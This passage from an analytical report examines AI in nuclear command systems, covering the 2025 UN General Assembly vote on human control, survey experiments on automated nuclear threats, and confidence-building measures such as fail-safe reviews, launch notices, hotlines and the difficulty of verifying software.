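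Neither account presents the Shenzhen understanding as a replacement for the 2024 sentence, but a government could still treat the newer, vaguer wording as the one in force. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could settle which wording applies by using the same statement in both readouts and mentioning nuclear weapons in it.

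## Why nuclear-armed states withhold fuller assurances

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although all three had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions and repeated the promise when explaining their votes. The UN debate suggests they had ordinary reasons for opposing the resolution, though they gave only some of them openly. Someone who suspects them of automating their nuclear forces could still take their votes as a sign that the promise is empty.

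### What the Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It urges "nuclear-weapon States" to publish policies saying that these systems will stay under human control and will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also calls on those states to put the policies into practice and, "without prejudice to national security", to tell other governments voluntarily how they have done so. The resolution calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda.

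Mexico drafted the non-binding text and presented it to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate said the text proposed no new mechanism and had no implications for the UN budget.

The Assembly's demand is broader in one respect than the three allies' promise. The promise covers actions "critical" to informing and executing a nuclear decision, while the demand covers whole communications systems and makes no exception for minor tasks. On a strict reading, software that reroutes a message around jamming before an operator notices the problem might breach the demand but not the promise. A looser reading of "oversight" would allow it. The allies did not cite this difference as a reason for voting no.

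### How the nuclear-armed states voted

Six of the nine opponents were nuclear-armed states. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea as opponents, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained when the First Committee voted on the draft on 31 October and did not vote against it in December.

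The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs, according to the United Nations roll call. One describes the technical limits of AI, including malfunctions, intrusions and hallucinations (false outputs presented as fact). The other put the subject on the agenda for 2026.

| State | Paragraph on AI's technical limits | Paragraph on returning to the subject in 2026 | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
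| United States, Britain, France | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia, Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| China, India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Abstained |

North Korea's position is the hardest to interpret because it abstained on both paragraphs and then opposed the whole text. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a record kept by the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will, lists neither North Korea nor Israel among the states that explained their votes on this resolution.

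The other 29 NATO members abstained in the committee, as did Japan and South Korea. Most of them probably did not want to vote against their nuclear-armed allies or oppose a principle those allies had endorsed, since so many governments are unlikely to have reached the same view of AI in nuclear command independently. Australia, which also relies on American protection, voted in favour, so allies had some freedom to choose.

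### The reasons they gave

In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, made only one criticism of the AI resolution, that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The next sentence repeats the three countries' commitment to human control. Most of the statement is about other nuclear resolutions.

The criticism is accurate, because the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification, and none for early warning. But governments with the same complaint voted three ways. Australia told the committee that the text needed more balance, and still supported it. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) shows that Switzerland also voted in favour, despite wanting more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan and India abstained, partly because of the balance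 between risks and benefits, although Japan had voted for the paragraph on returning to the subject. The complaint can therefore explain why a government was unenthusiastic, but not why the three allies voted no.

The United States also objected more broadly to the UN's involvement in AI. In the same session, it opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general, which it had supported the year before. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralised control over a critical technology". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes both American votes as consistent with President Trump's aim of dominance in AI. Britain and France did not join the United States in opposing the general resolution, so this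 objection does not explain their votes on the nuclear resolution.

Their opposition probably had more to do with disarmament. The Assembly begins resolution 80/23 by reaffirming that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and most of the demands apply "pending" that elimination. Britain, France and the United States rejected several other disarmament resolutions in the same statement. They may have been willing to promise human control in their own words, but not as a temporary measure on the way to giving up the weapons. They did not say this, so it is an inference from how they voted.

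Russia gave fuller reasons. Its delegate said that separating AI from the wider subject of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that such sensitive matters were mainly for nuclear-armed states to discuss. He also called the initiative premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" and "human control" meant. This resembles Russia's complaint about the term "meaningful human control", but the lack of agreed definitions is a strange reason to oppose returning to the subject a year later, when delegates could have worked on them. Russia's votes make more sense if it mainly objected to the forum.

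India's delegate said that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI could improve nuclear command and that governments should not stigmatise a whole technology. India also thought some of the concepts needed more discussion. Its reasons overlapped with those of both the allies and Russia, but India abstained.

### What the resolution's supporters fear

In the preamble to its resolution, the Assembly observes that states are putting AI into more and more of their military systems. It is concerned about the "possibility" that AI in nuclear command could weaken human control, distort the picture that leaders see, and shorten the time they have to respond, leading to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use. The Assembly does not say that any state has given a machine launch authority, and the resolution's title refers only to "possible risks".

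Some supporters wanted stronger language. Egypt and Zimbabwe told the committee that the risks were real and not merely possible, though neither named a country that had created them. Zimbabwe also worried that a resolution about controlling nuclear weapons might seem to accept them. In its written statement, Zimbabwe (2025) said its vote was not "a license for any use or threat of use" and called for "total and uncompromised human control" until the weapons are gone. Iran praised the emphasis on meaningful human control but said reducing risks could not replace disarmament.

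Non-nuclear states have no say over how the nuclear powers design their command systems, although a nuclear war could kill their people too. Two of the resolution's sponsors, Kazakhstan and Kiribati, have direct experience of other countries' nuclear decisions, because foreign governments tested nuclear weapons on their territory. Australia described the resolution as a signal that the rest of the world expects human control and more openness about nuclear policy.

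The campaign group Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* warns that adding AI's hallucinations, speed and unexplained conclusions to systems for missile defence and nuclear war planning would be "catastrophic". Switzerland was more cautious and abstained on the resolution's paragraph on technical limits because it thought the wording mixed up risks common to all digital systems with those specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

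The nuclear-armed states' votes on the resolution suggest that they do not want others to set the terms of their promises. Egypt complained that Mexico had weakened the text to win them over and that they had still refused to support it. Bjertén and Varella write that the opposition and abstentions of nuclear-armed states and some of their allies signal "grave danger", but the votes are weak evidence of that. A government planning to automate its nuclear forces would probably have opposed the resolution, but so would one with no such plans that disliked the UN's disarmament agenda.

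Two of the opponents, the United States and Russia, have since used their reports to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to do part of what the Assembly asked, although neither report shows that the resolution was the reason. They may have found it easier to make a promise in their own report than to vote for one Mexico had written. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, calls the resolution a cautious move towards risk reduction and identifies rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as its main limits.

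### Secrecy and ambiguity

A state has good reason to keep the details of its command system secret. If an opponent knew which software sorted the radar data and what that software discarded, it could design missiles or decoys to look like the discarded objects. It could also learn which links to jam.

But a government can say what people must do without revealing how the software works. An attacker would learn very little from the statement "An officer reviews every warning before it reaches the president." The resolution also allows governments to withhold information on national security grounds. Secrecy is therefore a better reason for leaving out technical details than for saying nothing about the rules, and saying nothing leaves outsiders to guess from the state's conventional forces.

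A government that is deliberately ambiguous wants its opponents to wonder whether a person decides. This goes beyond keeping its software secret, which it could do while still saying clearly that a person does. The main argument for such ambiguity is that it could deter a strike on the leadership.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker believes it has a 90% chance of avoiding retaliation if it kills the defender's leaders in a surprise attack. If it also thinks there is a 20% chance that a machine would retaliate without them, its chance of avoiding retaliation falls to 72% (80% of 90%). The risk of retaliation it expects rises from 10% to 28%, even if the defender has not built such a machine.

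The defender would give up this benefit if it firmly denied having such a machine. How much it would lose depends on the rest of its forces. If submarine crews would retaliate even after the leaders' deaths, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation may be only 5%, and the possibility of a machine would reduce it to 4%. Ambiguity about the machine therefore helps Britain, France and the United States little, but helps a state like North Korea more.

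Uncertainty about whether a state has an automated launch system discourages a surprise attack but could also make a crisis more dangerous. An opponent who believes the system exists must consider that it might launch by mistake, and could decide to attack its sensors and communications early or build a similar system. The government would find it hard to prevent either response because it has chosen not to give the obvious reassurance that no such system exists.

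### Better warning, verification and wider disputes

The promise of faster and more accurate warning is a good argument against banning AI from nuclear command. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Delegating Destruction* that faster processing is less useful against an opponent with a small arsenal, since there is less data to handle. The benefit is therefore probably greatest among the largest nuclear powers.

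It is a much weaker argument against promising human control. The Assembly's demand explicitly includes systems that already use AI, and it does not call for a ban. A state could use AI to filter radar data, keep people responsible for judging the result, and publish that policy. Governments may worry that a promise now will lead to calls for a ban later, but they could address this by stating which uses they intend to keep.

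Outsiders also cannot check such a promise. A missile silo shows up in satellite images, but the same computer can run software that waits for an officer's approval one day and software that does not the next. An honest state might therefore restrict itself while its rival cheats. And if a cheating state would make the same promise as an honest one, the promise should not reassure anyone much.

How much the lack of verification matters depends on what the honest state gives up. A leader loses almost nothing by promising to keep control of the launch decision, as in the Biden-Xi statement, even if a rival lies. Without verification, a promise to keep AI out of early warning would be much riskier, because a rival that cheated might gain a real advantage. Even an unverifiable promise has some uses, because officers and legislators at home can apply it as a standard and foreign governments can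 ask about it when they see something worrying.

Disputes over other subjects also make governments reluctant to talk. In their joint explanation, Britain, France and the United States accused one unnamed nuclear power of an opaque build-up and another of using nuclear rhetoric to support a war of aggression, clearly meaning China and Russia. Three days later, the American delegate named both countries and blamed them for the lack of progress on arms control. Russia wants to discuss AI only together with other strategic stability issues. A government may fear that a separate assurance on AI would give away a concession it could have traded for something else.

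Presidents Biden and Xi made their 2024 statement on AI while their governments disagreed about Taiwan, trade and the size of China's arsenal, which shows that AI can be separated from these disputes. But an assurance that required inspections or restricted useful software would be harder to separate from them.

### Why an automated threat might work

All the reasons so far are compatible with keeping people in control. A government might also withhold a promise because it wants to be able to automate a launch, or at least threaten to. Schwartz and Horowitz explain why this could be tempting but say plainly that states should not do it.

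The argument begins with the problem that a nuclear-armed opponent may not believe a suicidal threat, especially if the leader making it wants to seize territory rather than survive an attack. Thomas Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, in which a leader deliberately raises the risk that events will get out of hand. It is usually illustrated by the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Leaders can do something similar by putting missiles on high alert, authorizing junior officers to launch them, or staking their reputation on a public threat. But after any of these steps, a person still has to decide to launch, and that person may refuse.

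A computer would launch even if the result was suicidal, unless somebody had programmed it not to. A leader who switched on a machine that launches when the opponent crosses a stated line could therefore make the threat more believable and the opponent more likely to back down. The opponent only has to think that the machine might exist. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader could encourage this belief with a demonstration, a public announcement or a private message, or could stay ambiguous to reduce the damage to the country's reputation.

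Some scholars make a related argument for automating retaliation rather than a threat to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2019 article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, as an example of the case for a US version of the Soviet system. In this view, fast or stealthy missiles leave so little time to respond that an attacker might hope to destroy the command system first. Automation would make retaliation more certain, but it would also mean that a false alarm would start a war.

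### The experiments on British respondents

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the coercion argument in three survey experiments in Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions before collecting the data so they could not change them to fit the results.

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian troops in Estonia.

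In the non-automated version, people would carry out this threat. In the automated version, Putin also announces that Russian AI systems will launch the weapon automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the automated launch system is switched on.

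Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also said whether Britain should join NATO in crossing it, which measured the threat's effectiveness. Schwartz and Horowitz told the first public sample explicitly that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They removed those sentences from the later experiments because the wording might have exaggerated the contrast.

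| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference, about 39% for both |
| Support for crossing Putin's line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 percentage points lower |
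| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20% of those who read about the machine strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of the others. Automation therefore made the threat more effective, but it did not make most people give in, as between 42% and 47% still supported crossing the line, depending on the version. Automation did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed, or people's attitudes to military spending and nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz think this may be because any explicit nuclear threat already alarmed people so much that the machine could add little.

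The MPs' answers fit the theory less well. It predicts that people back down because they find the threat more believable, but the MPs became more willing to back down without thinking a nuclear attack any more likely. The nine-percentage-point difference is about ten or eleven people in a group of 117. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or they may have thought an unprecedented machine would be easier to use as an excuse for retreating. The experiment tested neither explanation.

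### What the experiments say about leaders

The participants played the people being threatened, so their answers are evidence of how a machine might affect its target but do not show that a Russian leader would want to build one. That leader would have to weigh the possible gain against the loss of control.

MPs are closer to power than ordinary citizens, but few would take part in decisions during a nuclear crisis. Respondents read a short text and had nothing at stake, whereas a prime minister would have intelligence briefings, military advice and calls from allies, and would know that a wrong decision could kill millions. Public opinion could still matter, because leaders may find it easier to back down when voters would accept it. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite earlier research that found the public and elites usually respond similarly to experiments, but their own results are a partial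 exception, since the public and the MPs differed on credibility.

The experiments' biggest simplification is that intelligence agencies confirm the machine is on. In a real crisis, the target would have to decide whether to believe that claim. If people gave it only a 25% chance of being true and reacted in proportion, the 12.3-point increase in the first experiment would shrink to about three. Real reactions might not be proportional, and the MPs' answers suggest that uncertainty can be frightening. Schwartz and Horowitz leave the effect of uncertainty to future research, so their results for a confirmed machine do not show that ambiguity would work.

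Another result weakens the case for vagueness, at least in coercion. In a third version of the first experiment, Putin's threat was only implicit, and respondents found it less credible and less effective than either explicit threat. That version tested vagueness about the threat, not about the automated system, but it suggests that a leader has to be fairly definite to frighten an opponent.

The theory also has a problem when both sides can use it. If NATO had its own machine, set to respond to any Russian nuclear launch, neither side could count on the other to back down. The machine in the scenario also relies on early warning, so a false alarm like the one Stanislav Petrov faced could set it off even if NATO had decided to back down. British voters saw this danger, but the MPs did not rate an accident as significantly more likely with the machine, perhaps because they assumed that Russia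 would test it thoroughly first.

Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia partly because it had made no public promise of human control comparable to those of the other major nuclear powers. Russia has since told the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members that human judgement will remain decisive. A future Russian leader could break that promise by announcing that a machine would decide instead, but other governments would then have to judge which of the two statements to believe.

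## Confidence-building measures beyond declarations

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) can provide some of the evidence a government needs when it doubts a rival's promise. They are agreed or unilateral steps that lower the risk of misreading or accident without limiting arsenals. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes them as Cold War tools for rivals who wanted to avoid an accidental war. He cites a standard division into four kinds: sharing information, letting in inspectors and observers, agreeing on "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting the readiness of forces. For AI in nuclear command, states have tried only mild forms of information-sharing and rules, and none appears to have offered inspections.

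### What makes a measure reassuring

A measure reassures a rival if the rival learns something new from it and can observe whether the state is carrying it out, and if a state with something to hide would find it difficult to fake. Advance notice of a missile test meets all three conditions. The rival learns the date, can observe the launch by satellite, and would notice a false announcement within hours.

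A pledge of human control is much weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has an automated launch system. Out of 100 such rivals, 20 would have the system. The 80 without it would all sign a pledge that humans will decide, but so would 18 of the 20 with it, because they lose nothing by signing. Of the 98 states that sign, 18 have the system, so a signature lowers the estimate only from 20% to about 18%.

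Now suppose the measure lets foreign officers watch a launch crew receive and check a practice order. Some honest states would refuse to protect secrets, so only 64 of the 80 accept. A dishonest state would have to hide its automation from trained observers, and only four of the 20 take that risk. Four of the 68 states that accept therefore have the system, so the estimated chance that an accepting state has it falls to about 6%.

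| | Pledge | Observed exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 80 states without the system | 80 accept | 64 accept |
| 20 states with the system | 18 accept | 4 accept |
| Chance that a state that accepts has it | 18 of 98, about 18% | 4 of 68, about 6% |
| Chance that a state that refuses has it | 2 of 2 | 16 of 32, 50% |

The bottom row shows a drawback of demanding measures. The 16 honest states that refuse the exercise now appear 50% likely to have the system. If a redesigned exercise exposed fewer secrets, so that 76 honest states accepted and still only four dishonest ones did, acceptance would lower the rival's estimate to 5% and refusal would raise it to 80%. The rival would then learn more from either answer. The pledge's "2 of 2" is correct only if every honest state signs. Real governments turn down pledges for unrelated reasons, as the 2025 UN vote suggests, so a real refusal is much weaker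 evidence.

### What states have adopted, offered and left to experts

By this standard, most of the measures states have adopted for AI are weak. The stronger measures in the table are older agreements about missiles and crises, which governments could extend to AI.

| Measure | Adopted by states | Offered or discussed by states | Proposed only by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | A loose definition of AI in the 2023 Political Declaration | "Common understandings", which the UN General Assembly called for in 2025 | Agreed terms for AI in nuclear command |
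| Exchanges on doctrine and testing | Talks among the Declaration's supporters, an effort the United States has suspended | Voluntary information exchanges, discussed in Geneva in June 2026 | An agenda for the five main nuclear powers on AI in warning systems |
| National fail-safe reviews | Two American reviews, with mostly secret results | None known | Reviews in all nine nuclear-armed states that cover AI |
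| Notice of changes to warning systems | Notice of missile launches, but not of new warning software | None known | Notice of exercises with autonomous systems |
| Incident reporting | A US-Soviet duty, from 1971, to report certain warning-system events | A US-China channel for AI incidents, still undefined | An "autonomous incidents agreement" |
| Crisis hotlines | US-Russia, US-China and India-Pakistan lines | A US-China memorandum on crisis communication | Procedures for AI failures and cyber disruption |
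| Limits on attacks against command systems | None specific to nuclear command | None known | A US-China promise not to interfere |

### The 2023 Political Declaration

The broadest set of commitments on military AI is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a non-binding text that the United States developed and invited others to endorse. The February 2023 draft had a nuclear clause. The Washington Examiner reported in *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* that the clause's wording closely followed the promise the United States, Britain and France had made the year before.

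No other country publicly signed that draft, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). The final version, in November, left out the nuclear clause. It had 32 supporters at the start of that month and more than 50 by March 2024, and Horowitz now counts 60. The clause may have deterred some countries, but it can't have been the obstacle for Britain or France, which had already accepted its substance.

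The final text has ten measures. The endorsing states agree, among other things, that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of AI, that militaries should test systems throughout their working lives and train staff to resist automation bias, and that operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures neither mention nuclear weapons nor exclude them. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the text applies to intelligence and decision-support software as well as to weapons. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration. On this reading, the software in a nuclear warning centre needs the same testing and training as any other military AI.

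A state could keep every promise in the declaration, though, without giving its rivals any new evidence. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but each decides for itself what is appropriate. They also promise that defence personnel will be able to audit how their military's AI was developed. Steene and Jenks point out that this means a state's own personnel, and that the drafters did not intend to give outsiders access. Russia and China have not endorsed the declaration, and Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that the United States has suspended its work on the process.

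### Shared definitions and exchanges

The declaration defines AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. This definition is broad enough to include the automated plume recognition that American satellites used in the 1970s. If a government told a rival that it had "AI in early warning", the rival would not know whether this meant a filter of that kind or a language model. More useful terms would distinguish fixed rules from learned ones, and software that sorts data from software that recommends an action.

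Shared definitions can't show whether a state is honest, because a dishonest state can adopt a glossary as easily as an honest one. But they make later answers more informative, since a state that has agreed what "recommends" means has less room to use the word evasively. In February 2025, about 30 American officials, academics and other specialists discussed AI and NC3 at a workshop in Washington. The resulting report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), recommends that nuclear powers start with shared terminology and confidence-building measures before attempting anything more ambitious. The participants knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging where AI belongs in NC3. If that is still true, the United States would have little to contribute to an exchange on the subject, because it would have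 no written rules to explain.

An exchange on doctrine would cover the rules each military follows, and one on testing would cover how it checks that its systems and people perform as intended. The usual model is the Vienna Document, under which members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) exchange military information and announce major exercises in advance. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin suggests that a version for AI could begin with voluntary exchanges on each country's principles for human control. He says these principles should, at a minimum, require that leaders know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

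Exchanges on testing would be harder to fake than exchanges on doctrine, because anyone can recite a principle. A visiting expert could ask how often warning officers catch errors that trainers deliberately introduce into the software. A military that runs such tests could give a figure, describe the failures and answer follow-up questions. One that doesn't would have to invent a consistent record. For a related reason, Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, want more scientists in unofficial US-China talks to identify technical problems and solutions. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and want Sandia's monitoring centre to play a key role.

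Horowitz warns that such openness could help a rival make its own AI more reliable and therefore more effective. This objection is serious for targeting software but much weaker for early warning, because a country is safer if its opponent's computers raise fewer false alarms. The main danger in early warning is that a state might reveal which objects its software tends to miss. Two governments could avoid this by comparing how they train and test their officers without sharing the software's error patterns.

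### The Geneva exchange of June 2026

States could discuss confidence-building measures at the UN's first meeting devoted to military AI in general, held from 15 to 17 June 2026. The General Assembly had ordered the meeting in resolution 80/58, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the agenda from the UN's disarmament office, opens with a session to give participants a "shared baseline". Academics, campaigners and companies could attend as well as governments.

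*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports on talks that were mostly about conventional war. Some participants warned that AI in nuclear command could cause escalation, and many said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The options they considered ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary information exchanges. Participants did not agree on any of these options, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding, but most thought further talks would be useful.

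The United States did not attend, and an exchange of information on military AI is much less useful without the country whose military AI worries others most. Russia attended and, according to Just Security, said that any dialogue must work by consensus and include all the major powers. It proposed holding talks in the UN Disarmament Commission, but this was unlikely to produce talks soon because American objections had kept the commission from meeting formally on its agenda earlier in the year. China supported a new UN process. NDTV reported that India's ambassador said human judgement must continue "throughout the AI lifecycle", which would cover design and testing as well as use.

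Most of the states present wanted a permanent UN forum, probably a working group open to all members, and several wanted it to focus on specific subjects such as confidence-building measures. The meeting produced no such measures. The disarmament office was to write a factual summary for the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn.

### Fail-safe reviews

A state can also conduct a fail-safe review on its own. This is a thorough check of the safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces one of the first known nuclear uses of the term "fail-safe" to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum. Bombers could take off on a warning but would not continue to their targets without a specific order, so if the radio failed, they would not attack. The Soviet Perimeter system worked nearly the opposite way, since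 broken communication links made a launch more likely. A reviewer could ask whether a crash or loss of data in any new software would make a launch more or less likely.

Only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews. An independent commission conducted the first between 1990 and 1992, and that review led to at least one physical change. In the late 1990s the US Navy added coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines. Congress ordered the second review in a 2022 law, citing new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. The reviewers finished shortly before President Trump returned to office in January 2025. By that October, Berghofer writes, the new administration had said nothing publicly about the findings or what it would do about them.

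France's Defence Code contains public rules on how the government controls the nuclear arsenal, though France does not use the term "fail-safe". These rules separate the people who keep the weapons secure from the people who carry out orders to use them. Britain has no single public document of this kind. A group in its defence ministry appears to monitor the deterrent's weaknesses, but the government says very little about it.

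In February 2026, several research groups, including the Grandview Institution in Beijing, called on every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards. Their statement, the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), was signed by a former Pakistani army chief, a former commander of India's nuclear forces and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The signatories also asked the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain to consider a joint statement of support. They stress that a state can review its safeguards without negotiation, a treaty or verification. In *Failsafe Reviews*, published by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Syed Ali Zia Jaffery similarly argues that a review is a practical confidence-building measure mainly because a state can do it alone.

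A secret review is easy to start but weak as reassurance. It may make a false alarm less likely, which benefits everyone, but a rival who learns nothing from it has no reason to change its estimate. A government could also announce a review, do very little and publish nothing. A review is hard to fake only if independent people carry it out and some of its results are visible. The American reviewers were partly independent and had access to secrets, so their work could satisfy Congress. A foreign government would learn more from a published rule or a budget that pays for new locks.

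AI also makes the reviews harder to do well. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, which no longer holds. Few people are qualified to conduct the reviews, because most AI developers do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review limited to certified nuclear equipment would also miss the intelligence software that shapes what a leader believes.

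### Notices, incident reports and hotlines

Nuclear-armed states already notify one another of some missile launches under agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union (1988), India and Pakistan (2005), and Russia and China (2009). No public agreement requires a state to announce that it has changed the software in its warning system. The closest published proposal is Gryazin's, under which states would give notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems.

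A short notice about a change to warning software might include the month of the change, whether the program detects, filters or recommends, and whether officers can still see the original sensor data. This information would be new to a rival state, but the rival could confirm little of it. An attacker could also learn from the notice when the system was untried and most likely to make mistakes. A state could reduce that risk by running the old and new software side by side for some months and announcing the change afterwards.

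Notices also have to reach the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, possibly for the first time in an alert. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crew. Software that compared each detection with a list of announced launches might have prevented the alarm if someone had entered the Norwegian notice.

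States can also agree to report incidents to one another after something has gone wrong. In a 1971 agreement with no end date, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A false track produced by software would arguably qualify. Horowitz proposes a broader "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and notify one another of accidents. He thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". The US-China channel for AI incidents, which is still undefined, could serve this purpose.

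A state's report of a fault is more reassuring if it comes before a rival complains. A state that admits to a fault its rival had not noticed embarrasses itself, so it has little reason to make the story up. If it calls a drone attack a software error only after the rival has complained, the claim is much less credible, because a deliberate attacker would give the same excuse. Horowitz notes how hard it is to prove that a software accident was an accident, and expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. A state that buys its AI abroad and cannot examine the supplier's software could not explain a fault to its neighbour. Arguello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* lists auditability and incident communication among the matters to settle when buying military AI.

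Hotlines let governments ask about such events directly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the first in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and it carried written messages, which are harder to misunderstand than speech. A hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Gryazin wants governments to test their hotlines regularly, create them where none exist, and add procedures for AI-related incidents and cyber disruption.

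A bare denial over a hotline is almost worthless as evidence, since an innocent government and an attacker would both deny an attack. A denial is much more useful if it includes details that the other side can check. For example, radar can confirm the statement "That is a weather rocket, and it will fall into the sea in six minutes." Even so, a president with ten minutes to decide may not have time to place the call. Hotlines are more useful in a crisis that develops over hours or days.

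### Limits on attacks against command systems

Several experts, including Colin Kahl, want states to promise not to interfere with one another's nuclear command. Keeping the promise would mean giving up cyberattacks that a state's planners might want in a war. A dishonest state could break it with little risk, because the victim may never find the intruder. The promise would therefore be a very poor way to tell honest states from dishonest ones.

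Promises not to attack physically are easier to check, because a damaged radar shows up in satellite images. A partial precedent is the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations, under which they have exchanged lists of sites every January since 1992. The agreement covers sites such as reactors and fuel plants, but not command posts.

A promise between two governments also does not bind a third. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that provided early warning of nuclear attack. A US-Russian agreement to spare such radars would not have applied to Ukraine.

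### Why software is hard to verify

Arms control inspectors could verify missiles because missiles are large, take years to build and change little from month to month. An inspector's count stayed useful for some time because a state could not secretly add hundreds of missiles the following week. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, inspectors visited bases and counted the warheads on selected missiles until inspections stopped in 2020. The treaty expired in February 2026.

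Software can change as soon as inspectors leave. Nor could inspectors determine how a machine-learning system would behave by reading its program, because it consists largely of millions or billions of numbers whose effects are hard to predict. Testing helps, but it can miss rare errors. If a program misreads one alarm in 10,000, an inspector who tries 1,000 independent alarms has about a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes.

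The software's role also depends on how officers use it. A program that is a modest aid in a centre where officers check the raw data becomes close to a decision-maker where they approve whatever it shows. An inspector could not tell from the code alone how a centre uses the program, and handing over the code would also reveal the system's weaknesses.

States could still offer partial evidence, and the most convincing kinds avoid the code altogether:

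- **Physical barriers.** If a launch requires two people to turn keys, and no cable runs from the warning computer to the launch equipment, an inspector can check the keys and the missing cable. This could be strong evidence about the sites an inspector sees, but it shows nothing about the quality of the advice the leaders receive.
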